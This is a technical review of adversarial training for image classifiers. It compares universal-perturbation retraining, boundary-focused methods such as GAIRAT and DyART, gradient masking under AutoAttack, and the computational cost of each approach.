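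For comparison, Sun and colleagues tried a method close to region adversarial training. They assumed the defender knew the attacker's target class, computed ten universal perturbations for it, and retrained the network with a random one added to about half the images. The retrained networks still assigned 22.3% of perturbed images to the target class and classified only 47.6% correctly. Their accuracy on clean images did not fall.

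TRADES, a form of sample-by-sample training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, cut the attackers' success rate to 2.2%, with 81.6% of perturbed images classified correctly, but it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Retraining on ordinary PGD examples left the attackers with a 45.5% success rate. These runs used no more than 5% of the training data, so they are weak evidence about full PGD training.

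Sun and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence. It searches for a perturbation that reaches the target class while keeping the entropy high, with a weight $\rho$ on the entropy. On the repaired ImageNet ResNet50, the attack succeeded on at most 0.1% of images at every value of $\rho$ they tried.

The perturbations in this test were probably computed before the network was repaired, which would make the result weaker evidence than it looks. At $\rho = 0$ the entropy term vanishes, leaving the plain attack. When Sun and colleagues computed the plain attack against the repaired ResNet50, it succeeded on 11.5% of images, over a hundred times the 0.1% they report here. They report no entropy-aware attack that was clearly computed against the repaired network, and no attack that uses a separate perturbation for each image.

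## Why might one perturbation protect against others?

Training on a universal perturbation, which is shared across images, gave Shafahi and colleagues' network some white-box robustness to PGD, so protection can carry over from one perturbation to others. We might expect this because universal perturbations seem to exploit features of the decision boundary that recur near many images, and because they often look like the class they push images towards.

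### Boundaries that bend the same way

A universal perturbation pushes thousands of images across the decision boundary, even though the nearest boundary point lies in a different direction from each image. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to the boundary's curvature.

Suppose an image is 1 unit from its nearest boundary point. If the boundary is flat, the image can move any distance sideways, parallel to the boundary, without crossing it. If the boundary instead curves around the image as part of a circle of radius 5, the image is 4 units from the centre, and moving it 3 units sideways either way puts it on the boundary, since $4^2 + 3^2 = 5^2$. If the boundary curves like this along the same sideways direction near most images, one perturbation in that direction can move most of them across it.

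The formal condition uses the step $r$ from an image to its nearest boundary point, scaled to length 1. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives, at that point, of the difference between the two classes' scores, and let $\alpha$ be the steepness of that difference. The theorem assumes an $m$-dimensional subspace $S$, shared by almost all images, in which most directions $v$ satisfy

$$\alpha^{-1}\,u^\top H\,u \ \ge\ \kappa\,\|u\|_2^2 \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in the plane of } r \text{ and } v$$

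A larger $\kappa$ means a more sharply curved boundary; the circle above has $\kappa = 0.1$. If at most a share $\beta$ of the directions in $S$ fail the condition, there is a single perturbation that changes the labels of at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of images and has length

$$\|v\|_2 \ \le\ \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this limit is 5.6 times the distance to the nearest boundary. Random noise has to be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times that distance to cross a flat boundary, where $d$ is the number of values in the image, or about 55 times for CIFAR-10.

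In the proof, $v$ is chosen at random from $S$. When $S$ has many dimensions, $v$ is nearly perpendicular to $r$ for any given image, so it moves the image sideways, and the image crosses the decision boundary because the boundary curves. Since a random $v$ works on that share of images on average, at least one $v$ must work on at least that share.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 training images to find the directions in which the decision boundary of a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10 curved most on average. They then drew random vectors from the subspace spanned by those directions. These vectors changed the network's labels for nearly 85% of new images, and random noise had to be five times as long to have the same effect. Along random directions in the full image space, the boundary was almost flat.

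If attacks on individual images also use the curved directions, retraining that moves the boundary farther from the images in those directions should help against those attacks. Flattening the boundary is not enough. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that how easily an attack succeeds depends on the distance to the boundary, not on its shape.

### Do attacks on single images use these directions?

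In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) identified the most curved directions for each class and found that FGSM, DeepFool and universal perturbations all had large components along them. The networks also relied on these directions to classify ordinary images. Adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes made one CIFAR-10 network classify images as frogs, largely regardless of what they showed.

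Johnson and Rim (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. For each MNIST image, they used the network's weights and active units to compute seven directions in which the network's output should be especially sensitive. They then removed the part of each AutoAttack perturbation that lay along those directions. This reduced the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, whereas removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.42%.

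Seven directions out of 784 therefore accounted for much of the attack's effect. But Johnson and Rim computed a new set of directions for each image, so the result doesn't show that different images share them. They also edited the perturbations after the attack had produced them, and an attacker who knew that those directions were blocked could have searched for better ones.

Their training results are more encouraging. They penalised the network's response to a few such sensitivities, recomputing them for every input throughout training. The resulting networks were as robust as PGD-trained ones for small L2 budgets but less robust for larger ones. Protection against a few directions can therefore extend to full attacks, at least on MNIST and when the directions are recomputed as the network changes. Region adversarial training uses only one direction, which stays fixed.

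*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* suggests that a perturbation shared across images covers only a small part of what attacks on single images exploit. Its experiment gave each training image a random new label, added a perturbation aimed at that label, and trained a fresh network on the result. Only the perturbation connected each image to its new label, so any success on ordinary test images had to come from patterns the network learned from the perturbations.

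Networks trained on perturbations computed separately for each image reached 74.5% accuracy, while the best network trained on universal perturbations reached 23.2%. Guessing among the ten classes gives 10%. The table shows the results for perturbations that each had to work on a small group of images.

| Images used to compute each perturbation | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Gain over guessing |
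|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 points |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 points |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 points |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 points |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 points |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 points |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 points |

Most of the useful signal had disappeared by 32 images, and Wang and colleagues usually computed a TUP on 10,000 images. The experiment is indirect evidence about overlap, because it measures what a new network can learn from the perturbations rather than the angle between them. Still, it suggests that a network retrained on a TUP is never trained on most of the patterns that PGD can use.

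### Missing concepts or familiar cues?

Wang and colleagues explain the carry-over differently. They argue that adversarial examples should reveal what a network has failed to learn about a class, but most perturbations look like noise. TUPs, however, contain recognisable patterns, which Wang and colleagues call semantic information. They believe retraining supplies the missing information and so helps against attacks of every kind.

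One experiment compared perturbations aimed at each CIFAR-10 class with the edges that an edge detector found in 1,000 randomly chosen images of that class. For all ten classes, TUPs had a higher cosine similarity to the edges than FGSM, PGD, C&W or ordinary universal perturbations did.

Part of that lead may come from averaging. A TUP is built from many images, which cancels out noise specific to any one of them, while FGSM, PGD and C&W perturbations keep that noise. Averaging can't explain the lead over ordinary universal perturbations, which also combine many images. That lead may come from the TUP's resemblance to its target class, since ordinary universal perturbations have no chosen class to resemble. A useful control would compare the frog TUP with the edges of cats and trucks as well as frogs.

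Perturbations from other attacks also contain outlines beneath the noise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged perturbations to remove noise, then compared the parts that followed an object's contours. Different attacks on the same image produced similar contours, with average cosine similarities between 0.43 and 0.64. This similarity may not mean that protection carries over, because these attacks worked by reducing the contrast of the object already in the image, and training on a TUP hardly covers that kind of change.

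Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, found a similar difference in an ImageNet network's scores. They gave the network an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, then checked whether the scores for the sum were more like those for the image or those for the perturbation. With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the image, so the perturbation acted as a feature and the image as background noise.

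By contrast, PGD perturbations made for a single image looked like noise to the network on their own. When one was added to its image, the network misclassified the sum, but its scores still followed those for the image more closely than those for the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such perturbations form features only in combination with the image they were made for. If so, learning to ignore a standalone sea lion pattern should do little to stop them.

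Strong universal perturbations also don't always look like objects. In one of Shafahi and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10, perturbations with geometric shapes and checkerboards reduced accuracy to between 13% and 14%, while a noisy-looking one reduced it to 42.6%. Jetley and colleagues found no clear link in meaning between their curved directions and the classes those directions affected.

Even a perturbation that looked exactly like a frog would not show that the network lacked the concept of a frog. A pattern can push images into the frog class only if it already raises the network's score for "frog". Retraining on cats with that pattern, labeled "cat", reduces the network's excessive reliance on it but adds no new information about frogs.

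Wang and colleagues could reply that the network hadn't learned that a faint outline isn't enough to make a frog, and that losing an easy cue makes it learn better ones. This is plausible, and accuracy on real frogs would help to test it. The network should recognise fewer real frogs after retraining if it has only lost a cue, and at least as many if it has learned better ones. But good accuracy wouldn't be conclusive, because a network that had learned to treat the TUP as a trigger could also still recognise real frogs.

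### Closing one direction

The geometry that supports carry-over is also the basis for the main argument against it. The curvature theorem gives a subspace of dangerous directions, and two perturbations drawn from it can be almost perpendicular. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this to explain why retraining on universal perturbations had helped so little. A network can become robust along some directions in the subspace while remaining vulnerable along others. They recommend suppressing the whole subspace.

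Making a linear classifier robust to one perturbation can leave it just as vulnerable to another. Suppose its score is $3x_1 + x_2$ plus a constant, with a positive score for the correct class, and an attack can change each input by at most 0.1. FGSM then lowers the score by $0.1 \times (3+1) = 0.4$. Training against a perturbation that changes only $x_1$ can make that perturbation harmless by setting the first weight to zero, which also cuts the FGSM shift to 0.1. But the classifier must then separate the classes using $x_2$ alone. If that makes the second weight grow to 4, the FGSM shift returns to 0.4.

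The table follows one input, with the constant adjusted so that its clean score is always 0.3.

| Weights | Shift from the trained perturbation | Shift from FGSM | Smallest budget that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.075 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.075 |

The last two classifiers are both perfectly robust to the perturbation used in training, but one is four times as robust to FGSM as the original classifier, while the other is no more robust to it than the original.

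The larger weight does harm only because the clean score stayed at 0.3. If training had multiplied the whole score by four, including the constant, the boundary would not have moved and the input would still be safe up to a budget of 0.3. Safety depends on the size of the possible shift relative to the clean score.

An attacker has far more alternative directions to use against a deep network. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, let PGD change only a random selection of an image's values. The attack's success fell markedly only when it could change less than about 10% of them. For L-infinity attacks, success depended on the budget multiplied by the share of values the attacker could change. By that rule, protecting one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would have the same effect as cutting the budget from 8 to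 7.997.

Closing a TUP should help more than this rule implies, because a TUP isn't a random direction. But Jetley and colleagues found that closing many important directions at once gave limited protection. They shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarged them again before classification, which discarded fine detail that attacks had used. Existing DeepFool perturbations then changed 41.7% of labels, down from 100%. Making the perturbations ten times longer raised the figure to 88.3%, though they were still less than 2% of the length of the images.

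After Jetley and colleagues discarded some directions, a version of DeepFool designed for the new set-up was as effective as before. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 57.8% to 48.1%, because the discarded directions had also helped with classification. The researchers also found that a class score is roughly a sum of separate contributions from different directions, so removing one contribution would leave the rest available to an attacker.

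### What to measure

The two accounts make different predictions about the gradients of a network before and after retraining. For each image, let $g$ be the gradient of the gap between the correct class's score and that of its strongest rival. Its overlap with the TUP is

$$a = \frac{(g\cdot r_t)^2}{\|g\|_2^2\,\|r_t\|_2^2}$$

The overlap is 1 when the two directions are parallel and averages about 0.0003 for a random direction in a CIFAR-10 image. If the overlap before retraining is close to that random value, making the model robust along the TUP's direction cannot explain much of the gain under FGSM.

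But a drop in overlap after retraining doesn't by itself show that protection carries over. In the linear example, overlap falls from 0.9 to 0 whether the second weight stays at 1 or grows to 4. The test should also measure the smallest budget at which a new attack succeeds when restricted to perturbations perpendicular to $r_t$. That budget should rise substantially if protection carries over, and stay about the same if the network has only shifted its reliance to other directions. The perturbations should come from PGD or AutoAttack, since gradients can be misleading after retraining.

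Existing methods can measure how much any single direction could cover. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026), which studies networks that recover messages from noisy signals, computes a universal direction from the average of $gg^\top$ over many inputs, where $g$ is the gradient of a smoothed loss. If the gradients all have length 1, the largest eigenvalue of that matrix is the highest average overlap any one direction can achieve. For images, a value near 1 would make a single perturbation a promising defence, while a value of 0.05 would mean that even the best direction misses 95% of the average squared gradient.

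*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) builds universal perturbations from the directions that a network's layers amplify most, and examines how the amount of amplification correlates with the share of images fooled. Comparing the amplification before and after retraining would show whether the network had become less sensitive overall or only along $r_t$.

None of these works compares networks before and after training on a single perturbation. Jetley and colleagues, like Johnson and Rim, measured overlap in ordinarily trained networks. Their results support the first step of the carry-over argument, but not the claim that making a network robust along one direction makes it robust along others. The closest evidence on that claim is the 2016 retraining experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in which newly computed universal perturbations still fooled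 the retrained network on most images. This is consistent with the network remaining vulnerable along other directions, but the experiment did not measure whether the new perturbations pointed in new directions.

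## Does sample-by-sample training focused on the boundary hold up against new attacks?

Sample-by-sample training avoids the main weakness of retraining on a single TUP, which may protect against only one direction of attack. Several groups have tried to improve sample-by-sample training by focusing on the images closest to the decision boundary, which are the easiest to attack. Many of these methods beat standard PGD training under the attack used in training. Most lose that advantage under AutoAttack, and GAIRAT, which focuses on the boundary most heavily, does far worse than standard PGD training.

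### Choosing where the perturbed image lies

Standard PGD training gives every image the same budget. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, argue that any fixed budget is too large for some images and too small for others. They define an image's margin as the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it:

$$d_\theta(x,y) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to } \hat f(x+\delta) \neq y$$

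If the budget is larger than the margin, lowering the worst loss within the budget does not necessarily increase the margin. Suppose an image has a margin of 3 and a budget of 8. Training can make the network less confident in its wrong answer at a distance of 8 while the boundary moves closer to the image, from 3 to 2.

Their method, max-margin training, works on the margins directly:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{\text{correct}} \max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\ +\ \beta\sum_{\text{misclassified}} L(\theta,x_j,y_j)$$

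A correctly classified image contributes to the first sum until its margin reaches $d_{\max}$. Ding and colleagues prove that a small enough training step on the nearest boundary point, with the correct label, increases the margin. They approximate that point by running PGD once and then searching along the resulting direction for where the predicted label changes. They also train on clean images, because without them the loss became so flat that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

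Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, keep the fixed budget but stop PGD early. They worry that a full-length attack pushes images of one class deep among images of another, which makes the training data hard to fit. Their friendly adversarial training therefore looks for the mildest example that still fools the network by some amount $\rho$:

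$$\tilde x = \arg\min_{x'\in x+S} L(\theta,x',y) \quad \text{subject to } L(\theta,x',y)-\min_k L(\theta,x',k)\ \ge\ \rho$$

PGD stops as soon as the network misclassifies the example, or a set number of steps after that. If the network never misclassifies it, PGD runs for its full number of steps.

The table shows how far each method would move two images if the budget were 8, each PGD step moved an image 2 straight towards the boundary, and $d_{\max}$ were above 12.

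| Training method | Image 3 away from the boundary | Image 12 away from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 8 | 8 |
| Friendly, stopping at the first error | 4 | 8 |
| Max-margin | 3 | 12 |

In a CIFAR-10 experiment with L2 perturbations, max-margin training left 20.4% of training images with margins below 0.05, compared with 37.8% after PGD training. For L-infinity perturbations, Ding and colleagues attacked each network with ten PGD runs and 310 transferred attacks per image. Max-margin training reached 47.2% accuracy at an attack budget of 8 and 18.9% at 16, compared with 46.5% and 12.3% for a network trained with PGD at a budget of 8. Max-margin training did slightly worse than PGD training at an attack budget of 4.

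Max-margin training lost that lead in a later comparison. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a larger network with each method and tested both networks with AutoAttack. Max-margin training scored 44.0% at a budget of 8, and standard PGD training scored 53.2%. Standard training was also ahead at 16, where max-margin training should have had its advantage. The stronger attack may be only part of the reason, because Xu and colleagues also changed the network and used early stopping and weight averaging, which may have helped standard training more.

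Friendly training looked steadier in its first tests. A large CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 46.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 45.3% under 100-step PGD and 46.8% under C&W. These scores were about the same as with standard adversarial training, and accuracy on clean images was 2 points higher. The main results don't include an AutoAttack score.

A later test gives some reason for caution. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) took the best network from each training run, as judged by 20-step PGD, and attacked it with 40-step PGD from five random starts. Accuracy fell from 51.2% to 46.1% for friendly training, but only from 52.0% to 51.3% for standard training. This gap did not appear in the networks saved at the end of training. Picking the best network with a weak attack may favour points in training when that attack is least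 reliable.

### Sampling around the attack's path

Song, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Regional Adversarial Training for Better Robust Generalization*, train on a spread of points instead of one. Their method has nearly the same name as region adversarial training but uses no shared perturbation. It runs PGD on each image and records the first point that fools the network, $x'_f$, and the last point of the attack, $x'_e$. It then picks a random point between the two and scales the perturbation:

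$$\bar x = \lambda x'_f + (1-\lambda)x'_e, \qquad \hat x = x + s\,(\bar x - x)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and on CIFAR-10 $s$ is a random number between 0 and 2. The formula doesn't clip the perturbation, so a perturbation of 8 can grow to 16.

The training label also depends on $s$. On CIFAR-10, the correct class gets a target probability of $1-0.45s$, and the rest is split equally among the other nine. The correct class's target is 55% at $s=1$ and 10% at $s=2$. At $s=2$ every class has the same target, so the label contains no information about the image.

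Song and colleagues compared their method with standard PGD training at a budget of 8. The query attack in the last column does not use the network's gradients.

| Data and training method | Clean | Ten-step PGD | C&W | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 86.9% | 47.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues | 93.2% | 70.6% | 65.5% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 60.0% | 24.3% | 24.0% | 26.5% |
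| CIFAR-100, Song and colleagues | 70.7% | 37.0% | 27.5% | 40.7% |

On CIFAR-100, switching the attack from PGD to C&W cuts the lead over standard training from 12.7 points to 3.5. The lead on CIFAR-10 holds up better, but 65.5% accuracy under C&W is surprisingly high for a network trained only on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The best such network in Xu and colleagues' comparison scored 54.7% under AutoAttack, which is usually only slightly stronger than C&W against networks with standard training.

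Most of the gain comes from softening the labels. Sampling around the attack path with ordinary labels raised accuracy under PGD from 47.7% to 52.6% and under C&W from 48.6% to 50.9%. Softened labels added another 18 points under PGD and over 14 under C&W, but they may cause gradient masking, so this added gain needs a stronger test. Song and colleagues checked for masking and found that iterative attacks beat FGSM and that larger attack budgets lowered accuracy, as expected without masking, but they report no AutoAttack results.

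### GAIRAT: weighting images by closeness

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) leaves the perturbed images where PGD puts them and changes how much each one counts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reasoned that even large networks cannot fit every adversarial example, so training should spend its effort on images near the boundary. They estimate closeness by $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps needed to fool the network, out of a maximum $K$. The weight on an image's loss is

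$$\omega = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

divided by the total for the batch. With $K=10$ and $\lambda=0$, the values in their main experiment, an image fooled after three steps gets a weight of 0.98 and one fooled after seven gets 0.02. An image that PGD never fools gets about 0.00005, so it practically drops out of training. These weights apply only in the second half of training, after 60 epochs with equal weights.

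In the first results, GAIRAT had 57.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 52.0% for standard training, on a large CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.031 (about 8 out of 255). It lost only about 1 point of clean accuracy. Its lead was still over 4 points under 40-step PGD with five restarts, and running PGD for up to 100 steps made little further difference.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested other attacks on a smaller network, ResNet-18, in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*. The last row of the table is for their fix for the method.

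| Training method | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 82.9% | 51.2% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| GAIRAT | 81.0% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 32.6% |
| Local reweighting | 82.8% | 53.0% | 50.5% | 48.6% |

GAIRAT leads standard training by 5 points under PGD but trails it by 16 under AutoAttack. It therefore fails on the mildest kind of unseen attack, one that differs from the training attack only in its algorithm.

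### Why did GAIRAT fail?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that GAIRAT did less well under other attacks. They argued that nobody should expect training on one attack to protect against all of them. But standard training also uses only PGD, and in Gao and colleagues' tests it lost less than 3 points between PGD and AutoAttack, while GAIRAT lost nearly 24.

Gao and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's weakness against C&W to the way it weights training images. They found that about four-fifths of the images had weights below 0.2, and that the 10,000 images most vulnerable to PGD were often not the ones most vulnerable to C&W. GAIRAT may therefore almost stop training on an image that looks safe under PGD but is vulnerable to another attack. GAIRAT still did badly under C&W when they trained it with C&W instead of PGD, which is evidence against a simple mismatch between the training and test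 attacks as the cause. They think counting steps gives useful weights only for PGD.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, strengthened PGD against GAIRAT by multiplying the network's class scores by 10 while computing the attack. This scaling never changes which class has the highest score, but it lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 53.8% to 43.9%. The same change made PGD weaker against standard and friendly training. They conclude that GAIRAT causes a subtle form of gradient masking, which extra PGD steps do not reveal.

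The formula for the gradient suggests how scaling can help. Let $z_k$ be the score of class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability the network gives it. The usual loss has the gradient

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\ne y} p_k\,\nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$$

PGD therefore follows a mixture of the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by each class's probability. When the scores are close together, distant classes influence the step nearly as much as the nearest one.

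Suppose the correct class has a score of 0.3, class A has 0.2 and class B has 0, and the attacker may change one pixel by up to 0.15. Brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises A's score by 0.1 and lowers B's by 0.15, while darkening it does the opposite. Brightening it by 0.15 would raise A to 0.35 and cause an error. But A has a probability of 0.34 and B has 0.28, so the slope of the loss with respect to brightness is $0.34\times 1 - 0.28\times 1.5 = -0.08$, and PGD darkens the pixel. B rises only to 0.225, so the network still gives the right answer, and more steps in the same direction do not help. If all scores are multiplied by 10, the probabilities become 0.26 and 0.035, the slope becomes positive, and PGD finds the error.

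GAIRAT may well produce such closely spaced scores, since it does little to raise the network's confidence on images that already look safe. C&W avoids the problem by comparing the correct class with only the highest-scoring wrong class. AutoAttack includes attacks that target the wrong classes one at a time, which may be why it lowered accuracy further.

GAIRAT uses an attack to estimate how far an image is from the boundary, and the estimate is too large whenever the attack misses a nearby error. GAIRAT then gives the image less weight than standard training would, which can keep training from correcting the error. Any method that ignores images with large estimated margins runs some of this risk, including max-margin training once an image appears to have reached $d_{\max}$.

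Gao and colleagues' repair stops images from dropping out. For each image, it divides the weight between the clean version and one or more adversarial versions $\tilde x_j$:

$$\Big[C-\sum_j \omega_j\Big]_+ L(\theta,x,y)\ +\ \sum_j \omega_j\, L(\theta,\tilde x_j,y)$$

If an attack has little effect on an image, most of the weight goes to the clean version, and the total cannot fall below $C$. This restored AutoAttack accuracy to 48.6%, the same as with standard training.

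Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried their own repair, which moves the weight an image loses on its PGD example to a C&W example. They also trained on 500,000 extra images. Their network scored 59.64% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.53% for an earlier method that used the same extra images without the reweighting. Both repairs removed the damage, but favouring images near the boundary still gave no measurable benefit.

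### Controlling how the boundary moves

Xu and colleagues asked whether standard training moves the boundary in the right direction at all. For each image, they found the nearest boundary point $\hat x$ and calculated how fast the margin $R$ changes as the weights change:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat x,\theta)\cdot\theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat x,\theta)\|_1}$$

Here $\phi$ is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, $\theta'(t)$ is the direction in which training moves the weights, and the formula is for L-infinity margins. A negative value means that the boundary is approaching the image. In a single step of PGD training, the boundary was approaching about 29% of the images with margins below 8/255, even though the step was computed on those images.

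Their method, dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), adds a penalty for small margins to the ordinary loss on clean images:

$$h(R) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R} \ \text{ if } R<r_0, \qquad h(R)=0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The penalty falls more steeply at small margins, so training prioritizes increasing those. To save time, DyART measures the distance to a smoothed version of the boundary, which lies slightly closer to the image than the real one. On a partly trained ordinary network, the boundary was approaching 29.2% of the most vulnerable images, and DyART cut that share to 15.3%.

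The table shows Xu and colleagues' AutoAttack results for a large CIFAR-10 network, WRN-28-10, at three budgets. They chose each method's settings for the best accuracy at a budget of 8. TRADES balances clean accuracy against robustness. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced MAIL, which weights images by margins in the network's output instead of counting PGD steps. The table shows MAIL combined with TRADES.

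| Training method | Clean | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 85.7% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| Max-margin | 83.2% | 64.4% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| GAIRAT | 86.6% | 64.6% | 38.2% | 7.6% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 84.0% | 69.1% | 50.1% | 17.0% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 20.8% |

GAIRAT is again far behind TRADES, and adding MAIL's weights to TRADES lowers robust accuracy by about 4 points at a budget of 8. DyART is the only boundary-focused method in the table that keeps up with TRADES. It leads by 0.4 points at a budget of 8, and its clean accuracy is nearly 3 points higher.

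DyART may hold up against new attacks because it only mildly favors images near the boundary. With the CIFAR-10 settings ($\alpha=3$ and $r_0=16/255$), the slope of its penalty at a margin of $16/255$ is still 83% of the slope at zero, whereas GAIRAT's weights differ by a factor of about 20,000 between the most and least vulnerable images. DyART's penalty ignores images with margins above $r_0$, but these images remain in the clean part of the loss, and their margins are already more than twice the usual budget.

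AutoAttack is also not completely new to DyART, which finds boundary points with a modified version of FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. DyART's result against AutoAttack is good evidence of robustness within the perturbation budget, but weaker evidence of protection against unfamiliar search methods.

### The position in 2026

Attacks have continued to improve. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) tested twelve recent robust networks with several forms of APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD used in AutoAttack. The table compares APGD using the ordinary loss with APGD aimed at individual wrong classes, for three WRN-28-10 networks at a budget of 8.

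| Data | Ordinary loss | Aimed at individual classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.1% | 38.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.4% | 31.3% |

PGD with the ordinary loss therefore overstates robustness by 3 to 6 points even on these networks, none of which were trained with the boundary-focused methods above. GAIRAT's original lead of nearly 6 points falls within that range of error. The targeted attack took about six times as long on CIFAR-100, but a new variant that switches from the ordinary loss to a scale-free one got within 0.2 points of it in about the same time as the faster attack, so testing a new training method properly no longer requires much computing.

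The CIFAR-10 network in the table came from a 2023 project that added images made by diffusion models to its training data. Xu and colleagues used DyART and generated images to train a network of the same design, which reached 63.9% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 67.3% and 92.4% for the 2023 network. The two may have used different amounts of generated data, so the comparison is loose, but it provides no evidence that controlling the boundary's movement adds robustness once such data is available. Generated images raised DyART's score by 9 points, many times DyART's lead over TRADES.

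## Which kind of training gives more robustness for its cost?

Region adversarial training saves computation by sharing perturbations between images, which makes it a good choice for a defender who worries only about universal attacks. Against attacks on single images, one-step methods that compute a separate perturbation for each image give much more robustness for a similar amount of computation. The best of them come close to the robustness of PGD training in less than half the time.

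### Counting gradient passes

Most of the computation in training goes into gradient passes. Each pass runs a batch of images through the network, then works backwards from the loss to compute the gradients. Ordinary training uses one pass per batch, to update the weights. FGSM training uses a second to compute the perturbations, so, as Wong and colleagues point out, an epoch takes as much computation as two ordinary ones. Seven-step PGD training uses eight passes, seven for the attack and one for the weights, which is four times as many as FGSM. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) reports the same ratio, with 20 million backward passes for an FGSM-type method and 80 million for PGD.

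The universal adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues normally makes two passes per batch, one for the weights and one for the shared perturbation. They also tried a simultaneous version, which takes both gradients from the same pass and so adds almost no computation. The table lists their CIFAR-10 results and the pass counts.

| Training method | Passes per batch | Clean images | Universal attack |
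|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Universal, simultaneous | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| Universal, alternating | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| FGSM | 2 | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| PGD (seven steps) | 8 | 87.3% | 86.1% |

Simultaneous universal training needs an eighth as many passes as PGD training. It matches PGD training's accuracy under universal attack and is 6 points more accurate on clean images. The simultaneous shortcut reduces robustness more on ImageNet, where it lowered AlexNet's accuracy under universal attack from 42.0% to 28.3%.

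This training no longer gives good robustness for its compute when the attacker can perturb each image separately. The alternating version scored only 17.2% under white-box PGD, and Shafahi and colleagues report no such test of the simultaneous version. FGSM training with a random start also makes two passes per batch, and it reached 46.1% under a stronger PGD attack in Wong and colleagues' tests. The networks differed, but that alone can't explain a gap of 29 points.

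Wong and colleagues used the same general speed-ups, such as lower-precision arithmetic, for both FGSM and PGD training. FGSM training took 12 minutes, while seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.7% accuracy. The speed-ups probably reduced training time more than the choice of attack did. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), the original PGD training of Mądry and colleagues took about four days on one graphics processor (GPU), though with a different network.

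*Adversarial Training for Free!* extends the simultaneous update to attacks on single images. It trains on each batch several times in a row, updating both the weights and the batch's perturbations on every pass. It divides the number of epochs by the number of repeats to keep the total number of passes constant. The method is free only in the sense that no pass is used only for the attack, and it may still need more passes overall. In Wong and colleagues' comparison, it took 21 minutes to reach 46.2% accuracy, while FGSM training reached about the same accuracy in 12.

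### What a TUP costs

Wang and colleagues give the complexity of computing a TUP as $O(n)$, where $n$ is the number of images in $X$, so doubling the number of images roughly doubles the work. This figure leaves out the work per image, which is considerable because the optimiser takes many gradient steps to find each push. They do not say how many steps they used or how long training took.

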